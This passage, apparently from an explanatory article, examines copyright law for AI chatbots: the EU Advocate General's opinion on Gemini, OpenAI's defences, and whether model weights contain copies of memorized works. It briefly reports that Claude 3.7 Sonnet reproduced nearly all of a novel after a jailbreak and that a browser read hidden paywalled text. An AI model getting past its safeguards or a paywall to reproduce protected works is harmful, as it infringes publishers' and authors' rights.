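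Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's advisers, delivered his opinion on November 3, 2026. He recommended that the court decline to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he still discussed training at length and took the view that the exception for text and data mining generally allows it, though he called some of his views on such hypothetical questions provisional.

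He was less favorable to Google on Gemini's answers. Закон і Бізнес's *Чатботи зі штучним інтелектом можуть порушувати права видавців преси* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the court's announcement, reports that he proposes two considerations. The first is whether the chatbot gained access unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall or a technical block on scraping. The second is whether the answer only reports the facts or recognizably reproduces how the article presents them, so that the user no longer needs to open the original.

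Under this test, a chatbot would generally infringe the publisher's right to make its articles available if its answers to relevant questions *systematically* contained recognizable expression from them. The company behind the chatbot would be liable if such use was part of its business model or if it had not taken adequate steps to prevent that use. The test would be much harder to apply to an isolated copy that a user obtained with a strange prompt. The opinion doesn't bind the court, which will rule later.

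The type of paywall would also matter under the opinion. A court would have to decide whether reading hidden text that the server has already sent, as the Atlas browser did, counts as getting around the paywall.

In New York, OpenAI defends ChatGPT's web browsing by arguing that it extracts facts and answers in its own words. OpenAI confirms in its brief that the model limits how many words from one source can appear in a response, but doesn't give the number. More than 96 percent of the copies the publishers complain about were short snippets in Bing's search results, and OpenAI never requested the pages those snippets came from.

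OpenAI also argues that publishers gave implied permission if they knew how to block its browsing software with robots.txt and didn't. The Times waited almost a year to add the block. The argument makes some sense for 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI said the software would obey robots.txt. It would be difficult to apply to visits since December 2025, when the company withdrew that commitment.

### Is the model itself a copy?

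American law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the help of a machine. A model's weights are stored on a physical device and don't change between requests. It is less clear whether a person can reproduce a work from the weights when the same request produces it only some of the time.

Lemley and Cooper think American courts applying current law will most likely take a functional approach and rule that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this result unsatisfying as policy. When they wrote, no American court had decided the question, and judges had only rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically an infringing adaptation of everything in its training data. Lemley discloses that he has represented the defendants in *Bartz* and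 *Kadrey*, although he had no clients as of July 2026.

Courts would still have to decide what "straightforward" means. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced a Harry Potter novel only for researchers who controlled how its output was selected, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of it only after a jailbreak. A program that can keep prompting a model can easily obtain even an unlikely passage. A functional test could also give different results for identical weights, because a new jailbreak could make a difficult extraction easy.

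The opposing view is that a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it, however hard the text is to extract. Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann defended a version of this view in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2025), arguing that memorization happens during training, so a user who extracts the text reveals a copy that was already there. The Munich court agrees that the copy exists before anyone asks for it. In the Suno case, it compared the model with an MP3 file, which discards detail but still contains a recognizable song.

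The Copyright Office's 2025 report is close to this position. It says the answer depends on whether the model has retained substantial protectable expression from the work. If it has, the report says there is a strong argument that copying the weights also copies the memorized works.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post about the ruling against OpenAI, objects that this stretches the meaning of reproduction by treating statistical patterns as fixed copies merely because someone might reconstruct the lyrics from them. An English court reached a result closer to that view in November 2025, when the photo agency Getty Images sued the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court held that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's images. The case concerned a different kind of model and different evidence, so it doesn't show how an English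 judge would treat a language model that can recite a novel.

The memorization view also needs a threshold. A language model gives every possible sentence some probability, so being able to produce a text doesn't show that the model memorized it. Researchers require a probability far too high to be coincidence, but a passage can easily meet that standard even if a real user couldn't extract it in practice.

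The choice between these views matters most for open-weight models. If the weights contain a copy of a novel, everyone who downloads them makes another copy, even if they never ask for the book. An output filter can't prevent this, because it doesn't come with the download.
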